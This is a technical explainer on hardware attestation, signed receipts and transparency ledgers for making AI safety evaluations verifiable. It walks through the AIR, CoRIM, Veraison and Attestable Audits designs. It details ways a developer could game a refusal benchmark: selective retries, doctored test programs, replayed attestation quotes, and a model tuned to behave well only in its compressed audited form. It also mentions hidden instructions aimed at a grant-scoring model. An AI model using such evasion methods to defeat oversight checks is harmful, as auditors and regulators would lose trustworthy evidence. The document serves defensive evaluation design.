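In the March version, a reader's software checks an AIR receipt in four layers.

1. **Parsing.** The software confirms that the file has the right structure, is no larger than 65,536 bytes, and names the expected signature algorithm and profile.
2. **Signature.** It verifies the signature with a public key that the reader has obtained separately.
3. **Claims.** It checks that digests have the right length, that the model digest isn't all zeros, and that there are no unknown or duplicate fields.
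4. **Policy.** The reader can set limits on the receipt's age, require a particular nonce, model digest or hardware platform, and reject a receipt ID that has appeared before.

One failure is enough to reject the receipt. The July version keeps the four layers but decodes all fields only after the signature check, so the software no longer interprets unauthenticated claims.

An AIR receipt can pass all four layers even if no TEE was involved. Anyone can create a signing key on a laptop, copy the measurements of a respected program into the right field, and sign. The reader still has to connect the signing key to the hardware, a step called key binding. The program creates its key inside the TEE at start-up and puts the public half into the attestation document that the hardware signs. The reader then:

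- obtains the attestation document and compares its digest with the one in the AIR receipt;
- follows the document's signature back to Amazon or Intel;
- confirms that the key in the document is the key that signed the receipt;
- compares the measurements in the two files, and judges them against Reference Values.

Without the third check, a developer could start the honest test program in a real TEE only to get a genuine attestation document, then produce all 500 AIR receipts with a doctored program elsewhere. The document and the signatures would all be valid but would come from different programs. Tsyrulnikov describes this substitution in the March version, which requires anyone who relies on a receipt as proof of a TEE to check the key binding but leaves the method to each platform. The July version keeps the requirement and gives exact methods for Nitro and TDX. Readers who rely on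 a production machine must also reject a TEE in debug mode, because that mode can give the operator access to the protected memory. They must normally reject a TEE with outdated firmware too.

The July version also shows more clearly how mature the design is. In March, Tsyrulnikov reported successful end-to-end runs on three cloud platforms, but according to the July version, only the Nitro software performs the full check. On the two Google Cloud platforms, the AIR receipt refers to a start-up document that doesn't contain the signing key, so the draft treats those receipts as signed logs with no proof of a TEE. Both listed implementations come from Cyntrisec, which now describes the main one as a demonstration.

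### What 500 AIR receipts would support

Suppose an auditor sends the 500 harmful requests to the developer's service, each with a fresh nonce, and gets an AIR receipt with every answer. A typical receipt is smaller than a kilobyte, so all 500 take up less than half a megabyte. One attestation document usually covers all of them because the machine produces it at start-up. The auditor checks this document once, then confirms that the same key signed all 500 receipts, that each contains the digest 9f2c...41, and that the request and response digests match the auditor's transcripts.

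A regulator who later receives the files can repeat most of these checks. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have changed an answer in the meantime.

AIR receipts could also connect the test to the service customers use. If the developer supplies them in ordinary service, a customer can request one in June and compare its model digest with the one in the March record. A match shows that the same model files produced both answers, as long as the program reports them accurately. Behavioural fingerprints and plain signed responses can't show this. The service might still behave differently than it did in the test, because a new system prompt or filter might not change the digest.

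The receipts don't contain a score. Someone still has to decide whether each answer is a refusal, usually with a judge model. The developer could also run the judge in a TEE and produce 500 more AIR receipts, each for a request that contains one of the original answers. A reader with the transcripts could match the two sets by hand, but AIR version 1 has no field that links one step to the next.

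The receipts also don't show whether the set is complete. An auditor who sends the requests knows how many there were, but if the developer runs the test and hands over the receipts, readers can't tell what it left out. Suppose the model refuses each of 500 requests independently with probability 94 percent, and the developer retries once each request that the model answered. If the developer keeps the refusal whenever the retry produces one, the expected score rises from 470 to about 498, and all 500 receipts it hands over are still valid.

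The sequence numbers might expose this, because they would run to about 530 with about 30 missing. But the count restarts with the program, so a developer could discard whole sessions and submit the best one without leaving a gap. The March version says that gaps indicate missed receipts. The July version calls the number informational and warns that a series without gaps doesn't prove that no receipts are missing. A ledger can't detect an AIR receipt that never reached it either, so readers would need a rule requiring submission or a test plan registered in advance.

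Finally, the receipts do not identify the 500 requests as an agreed test, so a developer could pick 500 requests that its model always refuses. The record needs a separate signed statement, such as the in-toto statement described earlier, containing the digest of the test set, the labelling rule and the number of attempts. The AIR receipts would then support the transcripts in that statement.

Dates also need outside evidence, because a Nitro enclave takes the time from its host computer, and whoever runs the host can influence it. A nonce shows freshness only to the person who chose it, so it is little use to someone who reads the record a year later. A ledger could establish both an earliest and a latest date. If the nonce is a digest of the SCITT receipt for the registered test plan, an honest program must have answered after the plan was registered. If the auditor then registers the AIR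 receipts, they must have existed by the date of that second registration. Tsyrulnikov proposes a ledger only for the latest date, and using a ledger's output as the nonce would require a loose reading of the July rule that whoever checks freshness must supply the nonce.

### Model digests, honest programs and graphics chips

According to Tsyrulnikov, a model digest proves that two sets of files are identical but doesn't show whether the model is correct, unbiased or safe. The July version adds that the digest identifies the stored files, not the calculation the machine performs. A server could load 16-bit weights and convert them to 4-bit in memory, which can lower a test score without changing the digest.

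The digest doesn't even prove that the program loaded those files. On either platform, the hardware signs measurements of the software, and the software then hashes the model. A dishonest program could hash one folder and load another, or sign digests of an answer that no model produced. Tsyrulnikov says that AIR doesn't protect against an untrusted signer.

This means the reader has to trust the program's code rather than the developer's honesty. That is an improvement, because an outsider can read the code, and the measurement shows whether the machine ran the version they read. But someone has to read the code and publish its measurement as a Reference Value. Otherwise, the enclave measurements identify a program the reader knows nothing about.

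AIR receipts also cover only the main processor. Large models do most of their calculations on graphics chips, which need separate protection and attestation. Under the July version, nobody may present an AIR receipt as evidence that the graphics chip was in a protected mode. The lack of coverage for graphics chips is probably the design's biggest technical gap for the largest closed models.

### Two neighbouring drafts

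Messous (2026), of Huawei, uses the same token format in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* to describe an AI agent (software that plans and acts with little supervision). The draft defines 13 claims, including the model's name and digest, an identifier for the training data, the services the agent may call, and how long it keeps data. Two of the claims concern telephone networks. The token describes the agent's general set-up, so it has no digest of a request or an answer.

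Its most useful feature for evaluation records is nesting. A service that combines a main model with a separate filter model could list both, each with its own digest and even its own owner's signature. But for a proprietary model that the agent reaches through a cloud API, Messous recommends including a model name that the Verifier can match against the provider's endorsement. With only a name, readers must again rely on the provider. Other claims describe things a running machine can't measure, such as the privacy method used in training, so a signature on them shows only who made the claim. The security considerations section of the February version is empty.

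Sharif's lifecycle draft links up to five signed records, each containing a digest of the one before:

1. the training data, as the root of a hash tree;
2. the model's weights;
3. a lower-precision copy, if there is one;
4. the deployment, which ties a signing key to particular weights;
5. each answer.

The third record links the digest of a 4-bit copy to that of the 16-bit original and lists how much each layer's numbers have changed. A customer could then see that the model in service was made from the tested one, though its test score might still differ. The five stages don't include evaluation.

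Relying on an AIR receipt with key binding requires trusting the hardware maker, while relying on Sharif's chain requires trusting the provider, which signs the records and publishes the keys on its own website. The deployment record can include hardware evidence, but none of the draft's verification steps checks it. A dishonest provider could therefore sign a consistent chain of records about a model it never ran.

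| | AIR | Agent profile | Lifecycle draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | One answer | An agent and its models | A model from training data to answer |
| Model digest | Yes | Yes, but a name may do for cloud models | Yes, linked to earlier versions |
| Request digest | Yes | No | Optional |
| Response digest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test set or score | No | No | No |
| Main source of trust | Hardware maker, if the reader checks key binding | Hardware maker, plus the owner of each part | Model provider |

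All three are individual proposals, and none is an IETF standard. AIR is the most current, with a second revision dated 5 July 2026 that expires in January 2027. The working group's document list from late November 2026, IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, includes it among related drafts that the group has not adopted. The February version of Messous's draft was due to expire on 27 August, and the March version of Sharif's on 2 October. The same list includes two drafts dated 25 and 26 November that, judging by their titles, aim to bind models and their results to RATS evidence, so the field names are likely to change before anyone settles on a format.

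### The chip maker's keys

Every AIR receipt that proves the use of a TEE depends on a chain of signatures. The hardware maker's root key certifies the key that signs attestation documents. That key signs a document containing the program's key, and the program's key signs the AIR receipt. The Verifier stores the maker's root certificate and accepts any chain that leads back to it.

Readers must therefore trust the maker to build the hardware correctly, guard its keys and certify only genuine chips. The maker may also have an interest in the result. Amazon designs Nitro, runs the cloud that uses it, and sells its own AI models. If Amazon tested one of those models on Nitro, the chain of trust would end with the model's own developer.

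Anyone who obtains an attestation key can sign false Evidence with whatever measurements the Verifier expects. Researchers have extracted such keys from current hardware. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible. This is a problem for evaluation records because a large developer may own the machines that test its models. Running the test in a neutral data centre would be safer.

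The Verifier can also accept only a short list of machines, such as ten servers in an independent laboratory, so that an attacker needs a key from one of those ten to forge a record. If it instead accepts every genuine chip from one maker, a key from any single chip may be enough. A short list makes it harder for outsiders to take part, but an evaluation service needs far fewer machines than a commercial cloud.

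When a maker learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate. Verifiers that check the revocation list will then reject new Evidence signed with that key. If the cause is a flaw in the firmware, the maker can issue an update and Verifiers can refuse machines without it. AIR defines no way to announce a compromised platform and leaves this to the Verifier.

Revocation works much less well for records that already exist. If a key leaks in June, a thief can use it to sign an attestation document dated March, and the signature will look exactly like a genuine one from March. A reader must then either reject everything signed with that key, including honest records, or accept the old records and risk accepting forgeries.

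A ledger can separate some of these cases. If the developer registered its AIR receipts and the attestation document on 12 March, nobody could have forged them with a key that leaked in June. But a key may leak before researchers or the maker announce it. Someone may have secretly extracted the key in February, and a developer that owned the machine had plenty of opportunity to do so.

The signature on an Attestation Result from March also remains valid after the revocation, since it depends on the Verifier's key. The result shows that the Evidence met the Verifier's rules as they stood in March. A reader with the original Evidence can check it again under the new rules, but an honestly run test may now fail because the machine ran firmware that everyone considered safe at the time.

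A provider could also use revocation to disown embarrassing answers by announcing that a key had leaked. In Sharif's draft, the provider decides when to report a compromised key. It then removes the key from its website, and customers must reject every answer signed with it. Even without a leak, the provider withdraws old keys after a recommended 30 days and keeps them in its own archive, so an auditor who arrives six months later has to ask the provider for the key. Auditors should therefore save the public keys, certificates and attestation documents on the day of the test.

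If serious doubt remains, the best remedy is to repeat the test on hardware with no known flaw. The model digest in the old record still shows whether the developer has supplied the same weights. The repeat is possible only if the developer has kept them, and the two scores may differ by chance.

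## Checking attested evidence against published reference values

Suppose the hospital receives Evidence from the developer's machine, with a signature that traces back to the chip maker. The Evidence includes a measurement of the test program, 7c1d...e8. The hardware would sign the measurement of a program that sends the 500 requests and counts the refusals, but it would also sign the measurement of a program that ignores the requests and prints 470. The hospital therefore can't use the Evidence until someone it trusts has published Reference Values that list the good measurements.

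### Who may approve a measurement

Anyone can supply Reference Values, so the hospital has to decide whose to accept. In the draft standard *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) say that ideally only whoever knows a component best should provide its values. For the refusal test, that would mean four different suppliers.

| Component | Best supplier of its Reference Value | Risk if the developer supplies it |
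|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The chip maker | It could approve a version with a known flaw |
| Test program | The program's publisher, or an auditor who has read the code | It could approve a version that invents scores |
| Test set | The test set's owner | It could approve easier requests |
| Model | The developer, because nobody else has the weights | It could name a model that it doesn't sell |

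The test program is the most sensitive of these. If the developer may approve its own version, a program that prints 470 will pass every later check. An auditor who wants to approve the program independently has to read the source code, compile it, and confirm that the result has the same measurement as the program on the machine. This works only if compiling the same code always produces an identical file, which programmers have to arrange deliberately.

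The model digest is different because no particular digest is good or bad. The developer only states which weights it calls "example-model".

### What a CoRIM manifest contains

The format in the draft, known as CoRIM, lets suppliers send their values to a Verifier in a compact binary file. A manifest holds one or more tags, each describing a component. In words, the publisher of the test program might issue this one:

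```
manifest id       refusal-test-2026
signer            publisher.example
valid             1 March to 31 August 2026
tag               refusal-test-program, tag version 0
  environment     refusal-test program, release 2.3.1
  measurement     sha-256  7c1d...e8
```

The environment identifies the part of the machine that the reference value describes, and the measurement is what the Verifier should find there. The manifest's creator signs it, and others may add their signatures, such as an auditor who has checked the code. A creator can instead send an unsigned manifest over a secure connection, but an evaluation record needs a signed one that third parties can check later.

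The Verifier processes Evidence and manifests in three stages.

1. It checks the Evidence and writes down the machine's claims, each labelled with the machine's key.
2. It looks for a Reference Value with the same environment and measurement. If it finds one, it records the claim again, this time labelled with the manifest signer's key.
3. It adds any Endorsements whose conditions the machine meets, such as a certificate number for that firmware.

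The labels let the hospital's Verifier require that an auditor, and not just the developer, has vouched for the test program. If nothing matches, the claim keeps only the machine's label. The Verifier then applies its owner's policy to decide what to accept. The RATS working group's charter, reproduced in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, puts the format of these policies out of scope. Two Verifiers with the same Evidence and manifest can therefore reach different verdicts, so a record should include the policy as well.

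As a shortcut, a CoRIM manifest can list several acceptable digests for each of several registers. The Verifier then accepts every combination, which could include some that nobody intended. Suppose two releases of the test program each go with their own test set, and the publisher lists the releases in one register and the test sets in another. The Verifier would accept all four combinations, including the two that pair a release with the wrong test set. The publisher can avoid this by writing a separate entry for each approved pair.

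An Endorsement could also carry the evaluation score. The draft mentions that Endorsements may contain test results, though in the context of hardware and firmware. An audit firm could sign an Endorsement that applies to any machine reporting the model digest 9f2c...41 and adds "470 refusals out of 500". When a customer's Verifier checked the developer's server in June, it would automatically attach the March result. Someone would first have to write a profile that defines the fields, because CoRIM's general-purpose number and text fields have no built-in meaning.

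CoRIM is nearly finished but still changing. Version 12, dated 1 November 2026, was in the working group's last call for comments. The draft lists one implementation, by the open-source project Veraison, which describes its software as alpha quality and compatible with version 6 of the draft. An informal IETF wiki page includes a call for ideas on how manifests should get from their authors to Verifiers.

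### An experiment with altered measurements

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested whether a Verifier would detect changes to a measured machine and to the record it produced. Each record stated what an AI agent did, who authorised the action, and the outcome. The agent's own software signs such a record, so someone who replaces the model or disables a filter can still produce one with a valid signature.

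The experiment used a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that many computers contain. A TPM doesn't run the agent or the model. It has registers that record what the machine has loaded, and software can change a register only by adding to it:

new value = HASH(old value || measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. On request, the TPM signs a digest of chosen registers together with a short piece of data from the requester. This signed message is called a quote.

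Sokolov ran a software imitation of a TPM on one workstation and filled four registers with simulated start-up measurements. The last of these represented the model. The data field of the quote contained a value derived from the digest of the agent's outcome and a fresh nonce. A small program acted as the Verifier by checking the signature and the data field, then comparing the registers with a stored good state. It gave these verdicts:

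| What Sokolov presented | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The approved state with a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different digest in the model's register | Contested |
| The first quote again, in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome with the first, genuine quote | Rejected |

In the refusal test, the outcome would be the score. A developer that tested a different model would get "Contested", and one that changed the score from 470 to 480 after the run could not use the original quote.

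The main weakness is that Sokolov never measured a model. The model's register held a stand-in digest, which Sokolov replaced with another digest to represent a swapped model. The experiment therefore shows that a Verifier can detect a changed register, but it doesn't test the harder task of getting a machine to measure hundreds of gigabytes of weights and then run those same weights. Sokolov suggests a Linux file-measurement facility as a possible way to do this, but acknowledges that not all systems measure their models today.

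Sokolov also warns that tests on an imitation TPM don't show how secure real hardware is. The agent record was synthetic, and the small Verifier didn't check a manufacturer's certificates or read CoRIM manifests. Each verdict is based on one kind of change, so "Expired" covers a reused quote but not, for example, a lapsed signing key. All four verdicts were to be expected, because they follow directly from comparing digests and checking signatures.

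### The replay that Veraison accepted

A Verifier's mistakes affect everyone who relies on its verdicts, so Birkholz and colleagues want appraisals to be auditable and reproducible. A follow-up study, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026), soon provided an example of such a mistake. Sokolov replaced the small Verifier with Veraison, which began at the chip designer Arm and now belongs to a Linux Foundation group.

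Veraison handles each kind of hardware with a separate module, called a scheme. Sokolov gave one of its two TPM schemes a CoRIM manifest with the TPM's public key and the expected combined digest of four registers. The TPM was again a software imitation. Veraison returned "affirming" for the good quote and "contraindicated", its worst verdict, in two cases: when the outcome differed from the expected one, and when Sokolov changed one byte of the quote.

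This set-up measured the agent's outcome into one of the registers, so the Reference Value depended on the outcome. That is awkward for an evaluation, because nobody can publish an approved measurement of a score before the test produces it. In an evaluation, the registers should cover only what is fixed in advance, such as the program and the test set, and the score should go in the quote's data field, as in the first experiment.

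Sokolov then found that Veraison had no equivalent of the "Expired" verdict. Veraison issued a nonce for each session, and the TPM signed it as part of the quote. But the scheme never compared the nonce in the quote with the one Veraison had issued. The verdict still included the session's nonce, so the check appeared to have taken place.

A developer could mislead a hospital by replaying an old quote. In March the developer's machine runs the approved test program, and the developer saves a quote. By June the machine runs a doctored program. The hospital's Verifier sends a new nonce, and the developer replies with the saved quote. The signature is genuine and the registers match the manifest, so Veraison returns "affirming" with the June nonce beside it. The hospital concludes that the machine is running the approved program now, although the quote only shows that it did so in March. The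 replay needs one genuine quote that matches the manifest, and it stops working if the hospital changes the expected key or Reference Value. It can't make a configuration look approved if the TPM never recorded it.

Sokolov read the code of five schemes. The other TPM scheme also failed to compare the nonces, though Sokolov didn't run it. The three schemes for other hardware, including AMD's and Arm's TEEs, did compare them. The use of an imitation TPM doesn't weaken this finding, because the flaw was in Veraison's logic.

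The fix adds a line of code that passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy software, and a short policy that compares that nonce with the session's. With both in place, Sokolov submitted the same quote twice. The result was "affirming" in the quote's own session and "contraindicated" in a new one.

Sokolov reported the gap on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a Veraison contributor proposed a change that passes on the nonce and adds tests for replayed quotes, and a maintainer approved it. The change is only a partial fix because it doesn't include the policy that compares the nonces. Sokolov doesn't say whether the project has merged it. Anyone who uses Veraison with a TPM can test for the gap by replaying an old quote, which Veraison should reject.

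Because the scheme does not check the data field, Veraison would also not check a score stored there. Sokolov's policy compares the field with the nonce alone, so it would reject a field that combined the nonce with a score. An evaluation would therefore need its own policy.

Readers' software should also use Veraison's overall verdict rather than the detailed scores beneath it. When the registers didn't match, the detailed score fell in the range for a warning, although the overall verdict was "contraindicated". For the replayed quote, the detailed score stayed "affirming" under the new policy.

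### Registering the manifest before the run

A dishonest supplier doesn't need a replay if it can change the Reference Values afterwards. CoRIM lets a tag's author raise its version number to add a missing value, or issue a new tag that replaces an incorrect one, in which case Verifiers must disregard the old tag. If the developer runs an unapproved program in March and persuades the publisher to add the program's measurement in April, a regulator who downloads the latest manifest in June will find the program on the approved list.

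The publisher registers the manifest of reference values on a SCITT ledger before the test, and the receipt shows when it did so. A manifest registered in March stays in the ledger even if the publisher issues a new version in April. The regulator can then judge the run against the values that applied on the day of the test and ask about any later additions.

A CoRIM manifest with one signature uses COSE_Sign1, the envelope that SCITT requires. SCITT also requires an issuer and a subject. CoRIM has fields for both, but the subject is optional. A publisher that fills in both fields should be able to register the manifest without signing it again. But CoRIM uses the subject field to identify the manifest, so a reader who searches the ledger for the model digest won't find the manifest. The registered test plan should therefore contain the manifest's digest.

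Registering a manifest doesn't make the configuration it approves a good one. A publisher could register a manifest that approves a doctored program or accepts fifty different programs, so it matters who signed the manifest and how many configurations it allows.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a logged manifest for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but applicants want to know that it applied the same rules to everyone. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest and puts it in a public log. The manifest contains digests of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and software, which fix the configuration without revealing it.

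The agency then assesses each application inside a TEE, which signs a bundle containing the result and digests of the original file, the cleaned text, the full input and the output. An auditor with this bundle can check five things:

- the hardware's signature leads back to the chip maker;
- the measurements match the logged manifest;
- the output has the recorded digest;
- the original file is the one the applicant submitted;
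- the timestamp comes from a trusted service and is earlier than the appeal.

A rejected applicant could therefore find out through the auditor whether the agency had used the rules it adopted at the start. Whoever runs the refusal test could treat its judge model and labelling instructions the same way, since they are also scoring rules that somebody could change after seeing the answers.

The agency's ordinary software, running outside the TEE, strips hidden text from each application to prevent applicants from slipping instructions to the model. If it also removed a legitimate paragraph, the hardware would sign an assessment of the shortened text. The auditor can detect this only by repeating the cleaning and comparing digests. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest in letting the agency maintain its own manifest, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. The log prevents the agency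 from quietly changing the rules afterwards, but the agency can still adopt unfair ones. Bicakci reports no implementation, so the resources the design would require are unknown.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a system in which users' devices check servers against a public log. Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. By Apple's account, each server provides signed measurements of the software it is running. Before sending a request, the user's device compares these measurements with an append-only public log of approved releases, then encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match can read it. Devices would therefore refuse to send requests to a server running altered software.

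The log lists digests of the software that Apple's production servers may run. Apple also publishes the software, so researchers can inspect a release and confirm that its digest is in the log. The log contains no test scores. A user can find out that a server runs a published release, but not how often the model refuses harmful requests or whether anyone has tested it.

Registration is compulsory in practice for Private Cloud Compute, because devices send no requests to a server running an unlogged release. Evaluation records lack this kind of enforcement. Apple could arrange it easily because it makes both the devices and the servers, but for the same reason users have to trust Apple a great deal. Apple designs the chips, operates the log, approves releases and writes the checking software. Researchers can look for problems in the published releases, but Apple can use a release without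 outside approval.

A developer that kept a similar log could link it to its test results by signing an evaluation statement for each release. Its app could then refuse to use a server running a release without such a statement. The developer would still control both the test and the app, so a hospital might prefer to use its own software and require a statement from an auditor.

### The full check for the refusal test

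Suppose a regulator examines the refusal test in June. The developer provides its registered record of 470 refusals, the Attestation Result with the original Evidence, and a statement signed by the test program inside the TEE. It also provides the publisher's manifest, the 500 requests and the transcripts. The manifest, the test plan and the record each have a SCITT receipt. The regulator needs the test plan because the seven steps below can't by themselves reveal selective reporting.

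1. **SCITT receipt.** The regulator recomputes the ledger's root from the record and checks the ledger operator's signature. This exposes a record that someone edited after registration, or one that carries a March date but entered the ledger in June.

2. **Issuer's signature.** The regulator checks that the developer's own key signed the record. A competitor could have registered a false score for the same model, and its record would have a perfectly good SCITT receipt.

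3. **Attestation Result.** The regulator checks the Verifier's signature and confirms that the Evidence covers the key with which the test program signed its statement. A score that somebody typed in on a laptop fails here. The regulator also compares the nonce in the original Evidence with the one the Verifier issued, because a Verifier with Veraison's gap would approve a replay.

4. **Reference Values.** The regulator compares the measurements in the Evidence with the manifest and confirms from its SCITT receipt that the publisher registered it before the run. This catches a genuine TEE that ran a doctored test program, as well as a program that the publisher approved only afterwards.

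5. **Model digest.** The test program's statement, the developer's record and the machine that serves customers should all give 9f2c...41. If the service reports another digest, the developer tested a different model or has since changed it. If the service provides no Evidence, the regulator can confirm only that the test and the record refer to the same weights.

6. **Test digest.** The regulator hashes the 500 requests and compares the result with the digest in the test plan and the one in the program's statement. A mismatch shows that the developer used different requests, for example by replacing 30 that its model usually answers. The regulator compares the labelling rule and the settings in the same way.

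7. **Score.** The regulator compares the 470 in the record with the count that the program signed, which would reveal that the developer had raised it from 440. It then hashes the transcripts to confirm that they are the recorded ones, counts the refusals again and reads a sample. Only this reading can reveal that the judge model labelled harmful answers as refusals. If the developer keeps the transcripts secret, the regulator has to rely on the test program and its labelling rule.

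## Attestable Audits: running a safety benchmark inside a sealed machine

In the last example, both the regulator and the developer could read the 500 requests. This is a problem for some safety tests, because a developer that has seen the requests can train its model to refuse those particular ones. An auditor that sends them through the developer's API reveals them to the developer. The auditor could instead run the model on its own machines, but developers rarely hand over weights that, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out, cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

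In Attestable Audits, a University of Cambridge prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer encrypts its weights and the auditor encrypts its test so that only a TEE can decrypt them. The TEE releases only the score, so neither side has to reveal its data to the other. The design is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the network, or who has the machine and copies its memory, which the hardware encrypts. It doesn't try to stop someone from cutting the connection.

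### Preparing, auditing and serving

The design has three protocols. In each, the TEE publishes an attestation that binds a new public key to its software. The other party checks the attestation much as it would for an AIR receipt, then encrypts its file with a fresh secret key and uses the TEE's public key to send the secret key safely. The TEE recovers the secret key and decrypts the file.

The preparation protocol is optional and exists because the prototype's TEE is too small for many models. The developer encrypts its full model and sends it to the TEE. The TEE compresses the model by storing its weights at lower precision, then hashes both versions, and the hardware signs the two digests together. The TEE sends the compressed model back in encrypted form and publishes the signed pair of digests in a transparency log. In the running example, the log entry would link 9f2c...41, the digest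 of the full model, to b83d...70, the digest of its 4-bit copy, without revealing either model.

In the audit protocol, the developer uploads the compressed model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test code and test set. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps malicious code in the test or the model from tampering with the rest of the system. It computes one hash of the model and another of the test code and test set together. It then publishes the score and an attestation in the log and shuts down.

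The paper describes this attestation inconsistently. According to the text, the attestation binds the two digests to the score. In the pseudocode, the hardware signs only the digests, and the TEE publishes the score beside them. Anyone who controlled the machine's network connection could then change the score from 440 to 470 without invalidating the attestation. Including the score in the signed data would fix this. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out replay protection, which a real system would need.

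The third protocol serves the model to users. The TEE downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its first attestation, so a user can see the audit score before sending anything. The developer then uploads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's digest doesn't match the one in the attestations. After the user sends an encrypted question, the hardware signs a statement containing the model digest, the question, the answer and the score, and the TEE encrypts the statement for the user. Nothing about the conversation goes into the log. If a model with a 94 percent refusal rate answers a harmful request, the user can give the signed statement to a regulator.

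Attestable Audits links an answer to a model digest, as an AIR receipt does, but also includes the audit score. However, each session needs a fresh TEE to keep one user's text from reaching another. Copying the small model into the prototype takes up to two minutes, so a busy service would need a pool of machines with the model already loaded.

### What secrecy changes

Keeping the test secret makes selective reporting harder. Each new TEE has a new key, so the developer can't reuse the encrypted test from an earlier run and has to ask the auditor to encrypt it again. The auditor therefore knows how many attempts the developer has made. A developer can still suppress a bad result if the auditor agrees to stay silent.

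Only one aggregate score leaves the TEE. This protects the developer, because a count between 0 and 500 carries about nine bits of information, too little for malicious test code to leak the model's weights. But it also means that nobody can read the transcripts. If the judge model labelled 30 harmful answers as refusals, neither the auditor nor the public would find out. The TEE could encrypt the transcripts for the auditor alone, but the developer would then have to make sure that the test code doesn't hide pieces of the weights in them.

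Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the protocols on several makers' hardware to avoid relying on Amazon alone, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the score more credible but puts the weights and the test at greater risk, since one broken TEE is enough to leak either. Some adversaries may be able to defeat any such design. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for governing models in service and rated none adequate against a technically capable state that runs the service itself.

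### Three benchmarks on four machines

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE that has no graphics chip (GPU). They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, XSum and ToxicChat. XSum asks for short summaries, and a program scores them by their similarity to a reference summary. ToxicChat contains messages from real chatbot users, and a small classifier model counts the toxic answers. For comparison, they ran the same tests on two ordinary processor setups and a GPU.

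| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain processor, 4 cores | Plain processor, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
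| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The first three columns use the same compressed model, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the smaller differences between them to chance in the sampling, so another attested run could give a different score. The scoring rule mattered more than the processor. About one in ten MMLU answers from the enclave was unusable, for example because the model didn't reply with a single letter, and leaving those answers out raises the accuracy from 51.4 to 57.4 percent. The rule is part of the test code, so changing it later would change the code's digest.

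At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but that is for the plain four-core processor ($2.61 to $0.12), and the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as that processor. Very little of the extra cost comes from the protection, because the enclave was only 10 percent slower than the plain processor with the same number of cores. The price roughly doubled because the enclave used only four of the eight cores on a machine that costs twice as much to rent. Most of the rest comes from running without a GPU.

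Even a factor of 48 is affordable for a single safety test. If the 500 harmful requests and their answers came to 100,000 tokens, the test would take about 15 hours in the enclave and cost less than six dollars, compared with eight minutes and 12 cents on the GPU. The size of the model is a much more serious limit. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about a factor of five, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7 percent for a Llama model of the same size. They also wrote that such protection didn't extend to several GPUs working together, but according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it now does.

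### A compressed model as a stand-in

The log entry linking 9f2c...41 to b83d...70 proves that an approved program made the second file from the first, but not that the two models behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues nevertheless intend the preparation protocol to let a developer serve the full model while convincing others that the audit of its compressed copy is "a valid approximation". A customer would then see a refusal rate of 94 percent attached to the full model, although only the compressed copy was tested.

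They support the approximation with a separate experiment on 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions got 56.2 and 57.5 percent of usable MMLU answers right and had almost the same summary scores. The 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that compression may have minimal effect on toxicity.

This is reasonable evidence about multiple-choice questions but weak evidence about safety. All three versions were compressed, and the only uncompressed model ran on different software with a different limit on how much text it could process. The toxicity sample is also small. Twelve toxic answers out of 500 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 4 percent, so the experiment might well have missed a doubling. Only 1.78 percent of ToxicChat's messages are attempts to get around a model's safety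 training, which would be about nine in a sample of 500. Compression could therefore make a model much less resistant to such attempts without changing the overall rate much.

The experiment also did not involve a developer trying to cheat. A developer who knew the auditor would test only the 4-bit copy could try to train a model that behaves well at 4-bit precision and worse at full precision.

Schnabl and colleagues reply that a GPU with built-in protection could run the full Llama model, though they expect larger models to need preparation anyway. They add that the preparation step could cover other changes, such as fine-tuning. This seems risky because a developer could fine-tune a copy to refuse more and have the auditor test it. The developer could then serve the original under the copy's score, and every attestation in the chain would still be genuine. Readers are safest accepting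 a score only if the served model and the audited model have the same digest. The third protocol permits this, because a developer can serve the compressed copy, at some loss of quality.

### A genuine run of a poor test

An attestation is equally valid whether the test is easy or demanding. In Attestable Audits, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test set beforehand. Users see only the digest, so they have to trust the auditor and the regulator to have chosen a demanding test. They can, however, use the digest to confirm that two competing models were given the same test.

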